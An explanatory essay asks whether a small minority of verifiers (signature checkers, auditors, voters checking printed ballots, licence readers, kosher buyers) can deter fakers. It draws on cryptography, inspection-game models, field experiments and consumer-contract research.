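# Whether a small minority of verifiers can keep a whole information ecosystem honest

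## The claim and its five premises

Few people compare a news clip with the broadcaster's original, read a program's source code before running it, or repeat the experiment behind a headline. A verifier is a person, organisation or program that checks an item against evidence and can report the result. Verifiers are a small minority in most fields. A common hope is that this minority is enough, because anyone tempted to put out a fake has to fear that a verifier will expose it, and so people who never check can trust what they get. Versions of this idea appear in cryptography, software, journalism and science. *Honest minority assumption*, a glossary entry from the blockchain project Celestia, describes a closely related "1-of-N" assumption, under which a system stays safe as long as one honest participant watches it and reports fraud.

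Suppose a newspaper digitally signs every video it publishes. Free software can check the signature, but only one reader in a thousand uses it. A forger is deciding whether to fake a video from the paper, using its logo, its caption style and the cloned voice of one of its reporters. If 50,000 people see the forgery, about fifty will check it, and any of them could raise the alarm.

The newspaper is imaginary, but such forgers exist. *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, a study by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reports that Russian fakes in the name of trusted news outlets rose by 850 percent in a year. According to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), NewsGuard counted at least 906 such reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 82 of them in the name of Euronews. The operators copied logos, on-screen graphics and sometimes a reporter's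 voice, and did not need to hack anybody.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys, which are very long numbers. The newspaper keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The US standards agency, NIST, sets out the procedure in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). The newspaper's computer first runs the video file through a hash function, a calculation that condenses a file of almost any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. It then applies the private key to the digest to produce the signature, which is sent with the video. A reader's software runs the same hash function on the copy it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the resulting digest. Anyone can run this test, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes it.

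Suppose the forger alters one bit of a genuine video. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1993), whose hash function produces a 160-bit digest, states that any change to a message will, with very high probability, produce a different digest, and the signature "will fail to verify". The forger cannot sign the altered file as the newspaper without the newspaper's private key. The same applies to a video made from scratch, which the forger can release only unsigned or signed with some other key.

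A signed original is an item that carries a valid signature of this sort. The signature shows which key signed the item and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the content is true, because the newspaper could sign a staged scene and the signature would still verify. The signature also does not show who holds the key. NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Something therefore has to tie the public key to the newspaper. This is usually a certificate, in which a body that the reader's software already trusts vouches for the link. If a thief copies the private key, the thief's forgeries will also verify.

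A failed check establishes even less. Under the same standard, it shows only that the signature does not verify for that data with that key, not whether the data is correct. A genuine video that somebody has trimmed or compressed fails the same way a forgery does.

### Who makes the claim

The plainest statement of the hope comes from private messaging. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the recipient can read them, but the sender's app has to get the recipient's public key from WhatsApp's own server. A dishonest server could hand out a false key. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) compares this to a directory that sends Bob's letter to Mallory's mailbox instead of Alice's. Mallory reads the letter, reseals it and forwards it, and neither Bob nor Alice notices. Users can detect the false key by comparing a "safety number" in person or over another channel.

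In 2017 The Guardian reported that WhatsApp's encryption had a backdoor. moxie0 (2017) replied in *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'*, on the blog of Signal, the group that created the encryption protocol WhatsApp uses. moxie0 concedes that probably not every user verifies safety numbers. But WhatsApp's designers had built the app so that the server could not tell who did, and so a cheating server would "risk getting caught by users who verify keys". The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* suggests such users were rare, reporting that almost nobody compared the safety numbers in Signal's own app. By moxie0's reasoning a few verifiers may still be enough, because the server cannot tell which users don't check. Signal nonetheless no longer relies on careful users alone. In August 2026 it introduced a system in which the app regularly checks its own user's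 entry and two outside companies audit the records.

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), by the philosopher Regina Rini, develops the idea most fully, though its own subject is how audio and video recordings keep people honest when they tell others what happened. Rini distinguishes two effects. The more familiar is "acute correction", in which someone produces a recording that discredits a false account. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, then handed over a 1972 recording on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied harassing a reporter. She released a recording from her phone, and he soon had to resign, though he still denied it.

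Rini thinks the other effect, "passive regulation", is more important. People who know they might be recorded have a reason to speak truthfully and carefully, even if they are not honest or careful by nature, because they fear being known as liars or fools. This works even if no recording ever surfaces. Rini's example is James Comey, the FBI director whom Donald Trump dismissed in 2017. Trump hinted that he had tapes of their conversations and later admitted that he had none. She argues that Comey must have known that Nixon had recorded himself in the same office, and so had good reason to give a true account whether or not tapes existed.

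Rini suspects, though she has no measurements, that false testimony has declined significantly since recording became widespread. She limits the effect mainly to public events, since few people expect a recorder at home. She fears that deepfakes, recordings fabricated by machine learning, will weaken the effect, because speakers who can dismiss a true recording as fake have less reason to worry about being recorded. Other philosophers have disputed that forecast, but her distinction is useful even if the forecast is wrong.

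*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same idea to tools that do not yet exist at scale. It describes five uses of AI for checking information, including notes that add context to misleading claims anywhere on the internet, track records for public figures, and a way to trace a claim back to its evidence. It accepts that most people will not seek out such tools, so one of its suggestions is to build them for journalists and other experts who help everyone else, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from discouraging lies, more than from helping individual readers deal with them.

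This expectation rests on the idea that a society can settle into one of two equilibria, states that persist because each person does best by behaving as the others already do. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public information is mostly honest. People disapprove of lying, and it is often worth someone's time to investigate a suspected lie, so people usually do better by being honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lies are common and unremarkable, liars face no serious penalty, and people often gain by lying. Forethought compares the two to high and low corruption, and suggests that a technology that makes honesty easier to monitor could tip a society from one to the other. If that is right, the same handful of verifiers might matter a great deal in one society and very little in another, because how much their findings hurt a liar depends on how everyone else treats lying. Forethought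 does not estimate how much checking it takes to keep a society in the high-honesty equilibrium.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. A check can tell an original from a fake.
2. Somebody checks.
3. Everyone gets the same thing that the verifiers checked.
4. The finding reaches people who can act on it.
5. Getting caught costs the faker more than the fake gains.

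If all five premises hold and the faker knows it, faking isn't worth the risk, so the readers who check also protect those who never do. A faker here is someone who knowingly puts out a false item. Someone who makes an honest mistake isn't a faker and has no plan to deceive that they could abandon. The newspaper example shows how the argument fails if any one premise is false.

The check must be able to tell genuine videos from forgeries. If half of the paper's genuine videos lose their signatures as people pass them from one app to another, a missing signature is not evidence of forgery, and the fifty careful readers have nothing to report. Standards for media provenance, which attach signed records to photographs and video, are an attempt to secure this premise. The premise also fails if someone steals the private key and signs a forgery with it, because the careful readers would then vouch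 for the forgery.

The check may also work but go unused. Each reader has a reason to leave it to the others, because whoever checks does the work and everyone is protected. This is free-riding. If one reader in a thousand checks, that number can fall to zero without anyone noticing. Forgers hold back because they expect a check, so a paper's reputation for watchful readers could protect it for a time after the checking stopped, until a few forgers tried their luck and got away with it. A forger has to estimate the detection probability, the chance that at least one verifier catches a given fake, which depends on how many people check and how good they are at it.

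The claim also requires that everyone get the same thing. Suppose the forger sends the video only to a chat group whose members never check anything, while the careful readers go on watching genuine videos on the paper's website. The share of verifiers in the population has not changed, but none of them ever sees the fake. Showing verifiers one version of an item and other people another is called a split view. The risk of a split view explains a WhatsApp decision that moxie0 defends. When a contact's key changed, WhatsApp chose not to block messages until the user had verified the new key. Blocking them would have revealed to the server which users had turned on the warnings, and therefore whom it could deceive without being caught. A public record does not by itself prevent split views. In Yen's account, Mallory could keep a second, secret ledger of addresses and show one ledger to Alice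 and the other to Bob, and each would find everything in order. This is why there is interest in transparency logs, which are public records that people can add to but nobody can secretly change or delete from, and in outside auditors who confirm that there is only one log.

Next, suppose a reader catches the forgery but tells only two friends, so the correct finding changes nothing. Reach is the share of people exposed to a fake who also see the finding against it. Rini notes that corrections rarely travel as far as the original fakes and are often believed less. Who needs to hear the finding depends on its purpose. It must reach the 50,000 viewers to correct their beliefs, but convincing one prosecutor, or one platform that can close an account, may be enough to hurt the forger.

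The last premise fails if the forger has nothing to lose. An anonymous operator abroad can drop an exposed account and open another, and Forethought describes honesty in its better equilibrium as holding "at least by non-anonymous actors". Even perfect detection doesn't deter a forger who expects to gain after the fake is exposed. Rini cites a Reddit user who requested a compromising fake video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, and wrote, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done."

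Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one can sometimes offset weakness in another. A heavy penalty can make up for a modest chance of getting caught, but not for no chance. Where the argument fails, fakes will not necessarily become common, because people also stay honest out of conscience or habit, or because they have nothing to gain by lying, but that honesty is not due to the verifiers.

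### Deterrence and correction

Deterrence means that someone decides not to make a fake because they expect to get caught and end up worse off. Correction means that someone makes a fake, a verifier finds it, and the truth becomes public. These correspond roughly to Rini's passive regulation and acute correction, except that her passive regulation also makes people more careful, whereas deterrence here concerns only deliberate fakes.

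Correction can happen without deterrence. Full Fact's *Video supposedly showing BBC News linking Indian passenger to Flydubai attack* (2026) examines a deepfake made to look like a BBC News report, which the BBC confirmed to the British fact-checkers was not real. The possibility of a fact-check had not stopped whoever made the video. Correction doesn't depend on the premise about costs, since a finding can correct readers' beliefs even if the faker faces no penalty. But it comes after the fake has been published, and it helps only the readers it reaches.

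Anyone can count published corrections, but deterrence is harder to measure because a fake that nobody made leaves no record. A long list of exposed fakes is evidence that verifiers are busy, but also that they failed to deter many fakers. A short list could mean that fakers are afraid or that nobody is checking. Evidence for deterrence therefore has to come from comparisons, such as how people behave before and after checking becomes more likely.

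### Exposure and withdrawal

Verifiers can put pressure on a faker through exposure or withdrawal. In exposure, one verifier publishes a finding and other people act on it. In withdrawal, verifiers take their own business or trust elsewhere, and they don't need to tell anyone.

A WhatsApp user who catches the server handing out a false key can withdraw by deleting the app or expose the company by publishing the evidence. Withdrawal affects a company only in proportion to the share of customers who check and leave. WhatsApp would lose one user out of billions, just as a newspaper loses a thousandth of its subscriptions if one subscriber in a thousand cancels. Publishing the evidence could lose the company a large part of its business, because everyone who hears the finding can act on it. This is why so few verifiers can be enough in moxie0's argument.

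Exposure needs an audience that listens and evidence that the audience can accept. Signatures help with the evidence when the signer is at fault. The recipient of a signed message can use the signature to show a third party who signed it, as NIST explains, and the signer cannot easily disown it later. A signature could therefore be used against a newspaper that signed a fabricated video, but not against an outside forger who signed nothing in the paper's name. The forger also has no subscribers to lose, so withdrawal has no effect, and exposure works only if somebody can find out who made the video or cut off the accounts that spread it.

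## How many checks it takes to deter a faker

If one published finding can be enough to hurt a faker, the faker's risk depends on the chance that at least one verifier makes that finding. Let N be the number of people who see the item. Each of them checks it with probability r, and a check exposes the fake with probability d. A single viewer then catches the fake with probability r times d and misses it with probability 1 − rd. If the viewers act independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 − rd multiplied by itself N times. The detection probability, P, is what remains:

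P = 1 − (1 − rd)^N

Suppose one viewer in a thousand checks (r = 0.1 percent) and half of all checks succeed (d = 0.5). If 10,000 people see the fake, the chance that somebody catches it is about 99.3 percent. With 100 viewers it is 4.9 percent, and with one viewer 0.05 percent.

How well a given share of verifiers deters a faker depends mostly on the size of the audience. A share that is ample for a widely shared video gives almost no protection to a letter to a US legislator, which may have only a handful of readers, or to an AI system's answer to a private question, which usually has one. But a large audience can also lower r, because people may leave the checking to others.

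The assumption that verifiers detect fakes independently matters just as much. An audience of 10,000 includes about ten verifiers. If all ten use the same detection program, which recognises half of all fakes, they all miss any fake that the program misses. The probability of detection is then about 50 percent instead of 99.3 percent, and a larger audience cannot raise it.

Clustering of verifiers has a similar effect. Suppose half of all large chat groups contain verifiers at twice the usual rate and the other half contain none. A forger who picks a group of 10,000 at random escapes detection about half the time, and one who knows which groups have no verifiers escapes every time. Differences in diligence between individual viewers do no harm by themselves, as long as the forger cannot choose who sees the fake.

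### What the faker stands to lose

Say that a fake earns its maker a gain G if nobody catches it. If somebody does, the maker forfeits the gain and suffers a loss L. On average the fake brings in (1 − P)G − PL, which is negative when

P > G/(G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent threshold for a state considering whether to break an arms control treaty it has signed. The condition has the same form as the usual economic account of crime. As Durlauf and Nagin describe that account, the probability and severity of punishment are separate matters for policy.

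Many fakers collect their gain before anyone catches them. A false rumour can move a share price within an hour, and a correction published the day after an election cannot change the votes. The faker's average return is then G − PL, which is negative only when P > G/L. If L is no larger than G, even certain detection does not make the return negative.

The table shows what this means for the example above, in which one viewer in a thousand checks and half of the checks succeed.

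| Loss on discovery (L) | P needed if discovery cancels the gain | Viewers needed | P needed if the faker keeps the gain | Viewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times the gain | 1% | about 20 | 1% | about 20 |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | about 210 | 11% | about 240 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | about 1,400 | Impossible | No number is enough |
| One ninth of the gain | 90% | about 4,600 | Impossible | No number is enough |
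| One 99th of the gain | 99% | about 9,200 | Impossible | No number is enough |

An anonymous faker belongs at the bottom of the table or below it. When L is zero, the average return is (1 − P)G, which is never negative however many people check, so only the cost of making the fake counts against it. The faker can also keep trying under new names. At a detection probability of 99.3 percent, about one fake in 150 still gets through.

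### Verifiers who live off their catches

So far r has been fixed, but a check takes time or money, and verifiers may check less when there is little to find. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which an inspector and a potential rule-breaker each choose what to do based on what the other is likely to do.

Avenhaus takes a case from Munich. In July 1997 the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported a complaint by the city treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. If there were hardly any inspectors, many passengers would stop paying, and checking would become profitable. If inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and there would be no fines to collect. Neither situation can last, and in the game's only equilibrium inspectors check some of the time and passengers dodge the fare some of the time.

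Suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.20. On average, dodging costs a passenger the fine multiplied by the chance of being checked, which equals the fare when inspectors check 5 percent of passengers (3/60). Checks break even when 2 percent of passengers are dodging (1.20/60). If fewer dodged, checking would lose money, the inspectors would cut back, and dodging would rise again.

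The same holds for any verifier who is rewarded only for catching cheaters, such as a freelance reporter who sells exposés. The rate of cheating settles at the cost of a check divided by the value of a catch. Checks always cost something, so that rate is never zero.

According to Avenhaus, the actual rate of checking in Munich was close to the model's prediction, but the fines did not cover the cost of the inspectors, as they should have in equilibrium. One reason he gives is that the checks were not truly random, because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work.

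Harsher punishment may not reduce persistent cheating. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) models crime as a game between criminals and the police, and concludes that raising the penalty doesn't change the crime rate. A higher penalty first makes crime unattractive at the existing level of policing. The police then have less to do and cut back until crime is as attractive as before. The new equilibrium has less policing and the same amount of crime, because the crime rate depends on what the police gain and lose by policing, which the penalty doesn't affect.

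In the Munich game, a higher fine reduces dodging only because the inspectors collect it, which makes each catch worth more to them. What a faker loses does not usually go to whoever exposed them. If a new law raised that loss from one times the gain to nine times, the detection probability at which faking breaks even would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. Verifiers whose income depends on catches could then check less until detection fell to that level, leaving as many fakes as before. Cheaper checks or a larger reward for each catch would reduce the number of fakes.

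This argument assumes that verifiers adjust quickly to what they find and that fakers calculate well. Neither assumption is safe in real life. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) instead studies one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-lived would-be offenders who reason imperfectly.

### Committing to a checking rate

A verifier can also avoid Tsebelis's result by announcing a checking rate and committing to it before the faker responds, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call leadership in *Inspection Games*. If the announced rate puts P just above G/(G + L), faking loses money on average and a calculating faker stops. Harsher penalties become useful again, because they lower the rate the verifier has to commit to.

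Avenhaus shows that leadership can work even when checks sometimes accuse an honest party. In his treaty example, an inspector can bring about steady compliance by always verifying and credibly announcing how sensitive the test will be. Merely choosing whether to verify doesn't achieve this once false alarms are possible, because verifying an honest state only leaves the inspector worse off.

A promise to keep checking at a fixed rate is hard to keep once it has deterred fakers, because every check then comes back clean and looks like a waste of money. A law or a contract can hold an auditor to that rate, but nothing comparable binds scattered readers, who can each stop checking without telling anyone.

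Deterrence also depends on whether the faker can see the checks being used up. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and a rule-breaker who can count them. When the inspector commits to a random schedule, the rule-breaker acts legally as long as any visits remain, but may only be waiting for them to run out. For example, with one visit to make within twelve months, one intended violation, and a penalty equal to the reward, von Stengel's formulas give a 1/13 probability that the inspector visits in the first month and an 11/13 probability that the visit is over before the last month. If the visit is over by then, a rule-breaker who has waited can cheat in the last month with no risk of being caught.

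### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested a promised check in a field experiment covering 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically around $8,800. A local team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for all the money. Teams could steal by reporting more rock, sand or paid labour than had gone into the road, so the false item was an expense report.

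Normally a project had about a 4 percent chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction started that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out the results at an open village meeting. To measure theft separately, Olken sent engineers to dig ten core samples from each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. His teams also surveyed local prices and wages, and built four short test roads to find out how much material goes missing when nobody steals.

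In villages without the promised audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages with it. The estimated reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and on whether small extra works such as culverts counted, and Olken settles on about eight. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. Olken infers that the missing share fell because the threat of an audit reduced theft, not because auditors demanded repairs. The comparison between villages measures this deterrent effect, which a count of exposed fakes would miss.

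These teams knew that an audit was coming, yet 19 percent of the spending still went missing. Auditors reported some problem in 90 percent of villages, but most were faults of procedure, such as missing receipts or a badly run tender, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. The chance of an audit was therefore 100 percent, but the deterrence condition should use the chance of a finding that led to punishment, which was far lower. Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6 percent where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

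Some of the cheating may also have moved to hiring for the paid jobs, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road than in other villages. Olken regards this as suggestive evidence that nepotism replaced theft, though he allows that the relatives might have been better workers.

Olken also tried to turn ordinary villagers into verifiers. Some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some of these also received anonymous comment forms. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither measure had a statistically significant effect on total missing spending. Invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. He tentatively suggests that workers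 came to defend their own pay, while a thicker layer of rock benefited everyone, so no one took responsibility for checking it.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, build on this experiment and offer another explanation. They find that villager participation had a large effect where no audit was promised and no effect where one was, and they argue that a credible official check can discourage people from doing their own.

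Olken's audits show that checks that are certain and public deter some cheating even where corruption is common. They are weaker evidence about a small minority of verifiers, because he raised the audit rate from 4 percent to 100 percent and tested no rate in between.

### Voters and altered ballots

Elections offer a test with many potential verifiers, each able to check only one ballot. In parts of the United States, voters make their choices on the touch screen of a ballot-marking device, which prints a paper ballot for a scanner to count. Malicious software could print a different candidate from the one the voter chose, and a recount would not reveal this because the paper itself would be wrong. Officials cannot rely on testing the machines beforehand either. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) argues that voters can interact with a machine in so many ways that feasible testing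 could miss a fault large enough to change the result. Detection therefore depends on voters checking their own printed ballots, because only they know what they chose.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They reprogrammed used voting machines to misprint one of the 13 contests on every ballot. The 241 participants believed they were trying out a new type of voting machine. Among the 91 who received no special prompting, 40 percent looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. In the detection formula, r was about 0.4 and d about one sixth.

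There is some dispute about how well voters check their ballots when they do check. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) concludes that most voters can verify a ballot but most don't. In a later experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), participants had to compare their printouts with the list of candidates they had voted from, and they made only four errors in 1,440 contests. Voters in a real polling place usually have no list and aren't told to make that comparison. *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* (Appel) reports a study by Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks in which half the voters did not inspect their ballots and the others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, on a ballot with 18 contests.

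Some kinds of prompting helped in Ann Arbor. A sign above the scanner made no significant difference. Spoken reminders after the ballot had printed raised the share of participants who reported the error to about 14 percent. When participants also carried a list of candidates to vote for, and a poll worker asked whether they had reviewed each selection, 86 percent reported the error, though only 21 people took part in that version.

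Even at 6.6 percent, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance that at least one voter would report a rigged machine that altered 100 ballots. But one report is not enough, because the voter cannot prove what she pressed on the screen. Some voters misremember and a few may lie, so officials will always receive some complaints about machines that work properly, and they can act only when complaints pass some threshold.

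Bernhard and colleagues calculate how many complaints an attack would produce in a contest with 100,000 voters and a winning margin of 0.5 percent, or 500 votes. To erase the margin by switching 250 votes, the attacker has to misprint about 268 ballots, because 6.6 percent of the affected voters notice and correct theirs. Around 18 people complain, fewer than one voter in 5,000. If officials investigated only once 0.1 percent of voters had complained, voters would have to catch more than 29 percent of the misprints to trigger an investigation. If the threshold were 1 percent, for a drastic step such as rerunning the election, they would have to catch more than 80 percent. With a very low threshold, an attacker could discredit an honest election by recruiting people to make false complaints.

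These figures are for an attacker who chooses ballots at random. Malicious software could escape detection more often by targeting voters who seem less likely to notice, such as those who skip contests, mix candidates from different parties or use large text. The participants were better educated than American voters in general and had nothing at stake, so the rates in a real election could be higher or lower.

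The attacker's task is much harder when few people use the machines. In Maryland, most voters mark their ballots by hand, and only 1.8 percent use a ballot-marking device. To overturn a margin of 0.5 percent by switching votes from one candidate to another, an attacker would have to misprint about 15 percent of the machine-printed ballots. Even if officials waited for complaints from 1 percent of the people using the machines, voters would need to catch only 6.7 percent of the errors, which is almost exactly the rate at which voters in Ann Arbor caught them without prompting.

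## Whether a few careful buyers protect the rest

A shopper can put pressure on a seller by buying elsewhere, without telling anyone, whereas a voter who finds a misprinted ballot has to report it before anything happens. In the 1970s economists worked out when a few careful buyers who go elsewhere also protect careless ones, and legal scholars call the result the informed-minority theory. The theory deals with high prices and harsh contract terms rather than fakes, but its careful buyers act as verifiers because they examine the offer and everyone else relies on them.

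### How comparison shoppers hold prices down

*Bargains and Ripoffs* (Salop and Stiglitz, 1977) models a market with two kinds of shoppers. As Varian (1980) summarises it in *A Model of Sales*, informed shoppers know every price and always go to a cheap store, while uninformed shoppers pick a store at random. All stores have the same costs. A store that raises its price loses its informed customers and sells only to uninformed shoppers who happen to pick it. If enough shoppers are informed, no expensive store can cover its costs, and everyone pays the competitive price, the lowest at which a store can stay in business.

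Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, point out a problem with a model in which shoppers become informed by paying for a list of the cheapest stores. Once every store charges the competitive price, any one of them can raise its price by slightly less than the list costs without making the list worth buying. The competitive price therefore lasts only if many shoppers can compare prices for free. Schwartz and Wilde assume instead that some people always visit several stores, because they enjoy shopping or decide beforehand how many to visit. Unlike a ticket inspector whose income depends on fines, these shoppers keep checking even when they find no overcharging.

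Their numerical example is a market for electric clothes dryers. Each dryer has a variable cost of $200, and the competitive price is $400. The other $200 covers rent and other fixed costs. Buyers will pay at most $500. Suppose a store with 100 customers gives up on comparison shoppers and charges $500. It makes $300 on each dryer instead of $200, but sells only to people who visit no other store. It needs 67 of them to bring in the $20,000 it made before. If more than a third of its customers compare prices, the increase loses money.

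The one-third figure depends on how much a store can charge buyers who don't compare prices. If they would pay up to $800, a store could profit by selling only to them unless two thirds of all customers compared prices. Senator Paul Douglas, who championed the US Truth in Lending Act, had thought that 10 percent of borrowers could police the credit market, while a national commission had put the figure at between a third and a half. Schwartz and Wilde say that neither justified their estimate. They cite surveys in which at least 35 percent of people buying large appliances had visited two or more stores, which would be just enough to meet the one-third threshold in their example.

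Schwartz and Wilde extend the argument from prices to contract terms. A store that wants careful buyers has to offer them a decent warranty, and since it gives everyone the same contract, careless buyers get the warranty too. This works only if sellers compete with each other, careful and careless buyers want roughly the same terms, sellers can't tell the two groups apart, and the careful group is large enough to be worth keeping.

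Schwartz and Wilde acknowledge that contract terms are harder to compare than prices. A seller can advertise a low price and put a costly clause in the fine print. Buyers who compare only prices will then drive down the advertised price without protecting anyone from the clause.

### How many people read software licences

American judges and legal scholars have often used the informed-minority theory to argue against regulating consumer contracts, but for a long time nobody had measured how many buyers read those contracts. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) measured this in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, using a month of browsing records from 45,091 American households that had agreed to be tracked. They studied visits to the websites of 66 companies that sold or gave away software online and posted the licence agreement where shoppers could read it but didn't have to.

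Only 55 of 120,545 visits to the companies that sold software included a look at the licence, or about one in 2,000. Many visitors may have had no intention of buying, so Bakos and colleagues also counted separately those who had started to pay. Over the month, 6 of these 3,534 visitors opened the licence, or 0.17 percent. In the version published in 2014, which used a larger sample of 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, again only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence.

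In the 2009 version, half of those who opened the licence closed it within 29 seconds, though the average licence had about 2,300 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. Shoppers were not getting the information elsewhere either. Bakos and colleagues examined visits to 25 popular technology and consumer websites, and in more than 148,000 shopping sessions they found three people who had looked at anything about licence terms.

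In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2014) describe a software company, PC Pitstop, that hid a $1,000 reward offer in its licence for anyone who read that far and got in touch. Four months passed before anyone claimed it. Schwartz had helped devise the theory that a few careful buyers protect the rest 35 years earlier.

Bakos and colleagues calculated that one reader in a thousand customers is too few to make it profitable for a seller to offer one valuable term, a year of free maintenance and support. They estimated from the prices of 520 software products that the term costs the seller about 20 percent of the product's price. For a $60 program with 1,000 customers, that comes to $12,000. If the seller leaves the term out and every reader refuses to buy, it loses one or two sales, worth at most $120. By this estimate, offering the term would be profitable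 only if about 20 percent of customers read the licence and refused to buy without it, roughly 200 times the share of readers the study found.

The 20 percent is a rough estimate, since companies may charge more for support than it costs them, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred to change the conclusion. Fewer readers are needed to make a cheaper term worth offering. Bakos and colleagues accept that a fairer clause on settling disputes might cost only 0.1 percent of the price, but they doubt that a seller would change even that clause to keep one customer in a thousand.

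Another of Marotta-Wurgler's studies compared licences that buyers could read before paying with licences they could see only afterwards. If readers kept sellers honest, the hidden licences should be worse, because nobody could read them before deciding whether to buy. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law Magazine that the hidden licences were no worse in a sample of more than 500 contracts. She concluded that the informed-minority argument does not hold up "in this market", and called for studies of other markets.

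None of this proves that sellers treat buyers badly. Bakos and colleagues say that fear of damaging their reputation may still restrain sellers, and that the study's data cannot test this. Marotta-Wurgler had earlier found that almost all of 647 software licences were harsher than the rules that apply when a contract doesn't cover an issue, but not all were as harsh as the law allows. Something was restraining some sellers, and it was probably not the people who read licences before buying.

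### Why so much food is kosher

If the number of careful buyers a seller needs depends on what it costs to please them, a tiny minority should be able to win a concession that costs the seller little. Kosher food, which complies with Jewish dietary law, is an example. The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013) reports that about 12 million Americans buy kosher-certified products, but only 8 percent of them are religious Jews who eat only kosher food. That is about a million people, or 0.3 percent of the population at the time, not much more than the share of software shoppers who open a licence. Yet Lytton, in *History of the Kosher Food Industry*, counts more than 135,000 kosher products from over 10,000 American companies, and says more products are labelled kosher than organic.

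A company that makes cake mix often finds it cheaper to make all of it kosher than to produce a kosher version alongside an ordinary one. Two versions would require separate ingredients, extra cleaning between batches, two kinds of packaging and more shelf space, and most other customers don't mind whether a cake mix is kosher. Suppose the company sells a million packets a year at a profit of 50 cents each, and certification would bring in buyers for another 20,000. Those sales would add $10,000 in profit, so certifying the whole product line pays if it costs less than about a cent a packet. The other customers then get kosher cake mix too.

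Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who worked for the Orthodox Union's certification agency from 1950 to 1972, tried to persuade the makers of Duncan Hines cake mixes to have them certified kosher. Atlanta Jewish Times' *Kosher Certification Sets Standard for Food Industry* reports that he argued kosher buyers were few but influential because they were concentrated in big cities. A supermarket chain in New York has far more kosher customers to lose than their share of the national population suggests.

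Less strict buyers also contribute to the effect. The other 92 percent choose kosher food for reasons such as health, taste, vegetarianism or lactose intolerance, and all 12 million buyers together make up about 4 percent of the population. The mechanism also depends on one product line being cheaper than two. With meat it usually isn't, because kosher slaughter needs specially trained staff and the meat requires further preparation. Shops therefore sell kosher and ordinary meat separately, and what observant Jews refuse to eat has little effect on what their neighbours buy.

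Refusing to buy also doesn't help people who cannot tell what they are buying. Lytton says that half of the meat sold as kosher in New York City in 1925 was not kosher. Observant Jews cared just as much then, but a buyer cannot tell how an animal died by looking at the meat. Lytton's book *Kosher* (2013) describes how independent agencies changed the checking by introducing common standards, training their inspectors and setting up safeguards against misconduct. There are now over 300 private certifiers. Shoppers only need a second to look for a symbol on the packet, whereas reading a software licence takes ten minutes and some legal knowledge.

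The shoppers therefore depend on the certifiers, whom the food companies pay. Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification a Model for Improving Private Food Safety Audits* (2013) reports that ordinary food safety auditors, who compete for similar fees, sometimes lower their standards to win clients. It credits the kosher system with avoiding this by using the demand for certification while resisting pressure to cut corners. A certifier's mark is valuable to a food company only while observant buyers trust it, so a careless certifier risks losing its clients too.

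### Buyers who complain

Only about one software shopper in a thousand reads the licence, far too few to hurt a seller by leaving. But by the detection formula, a licence with 10,000 buyers almost certainly has at least one reader, who could tell others. Bakos and colleagues mention a case from February 2009, when a consumer website noticed that Facebook had changed its terms of use to its users' disadvantage. Major news outlets picked up the story, and Facebook changed the terms again. The researchers add that hundreds of little-known software companies have no reason to fear the same treatment, because newspapers would not be interested in their licences.

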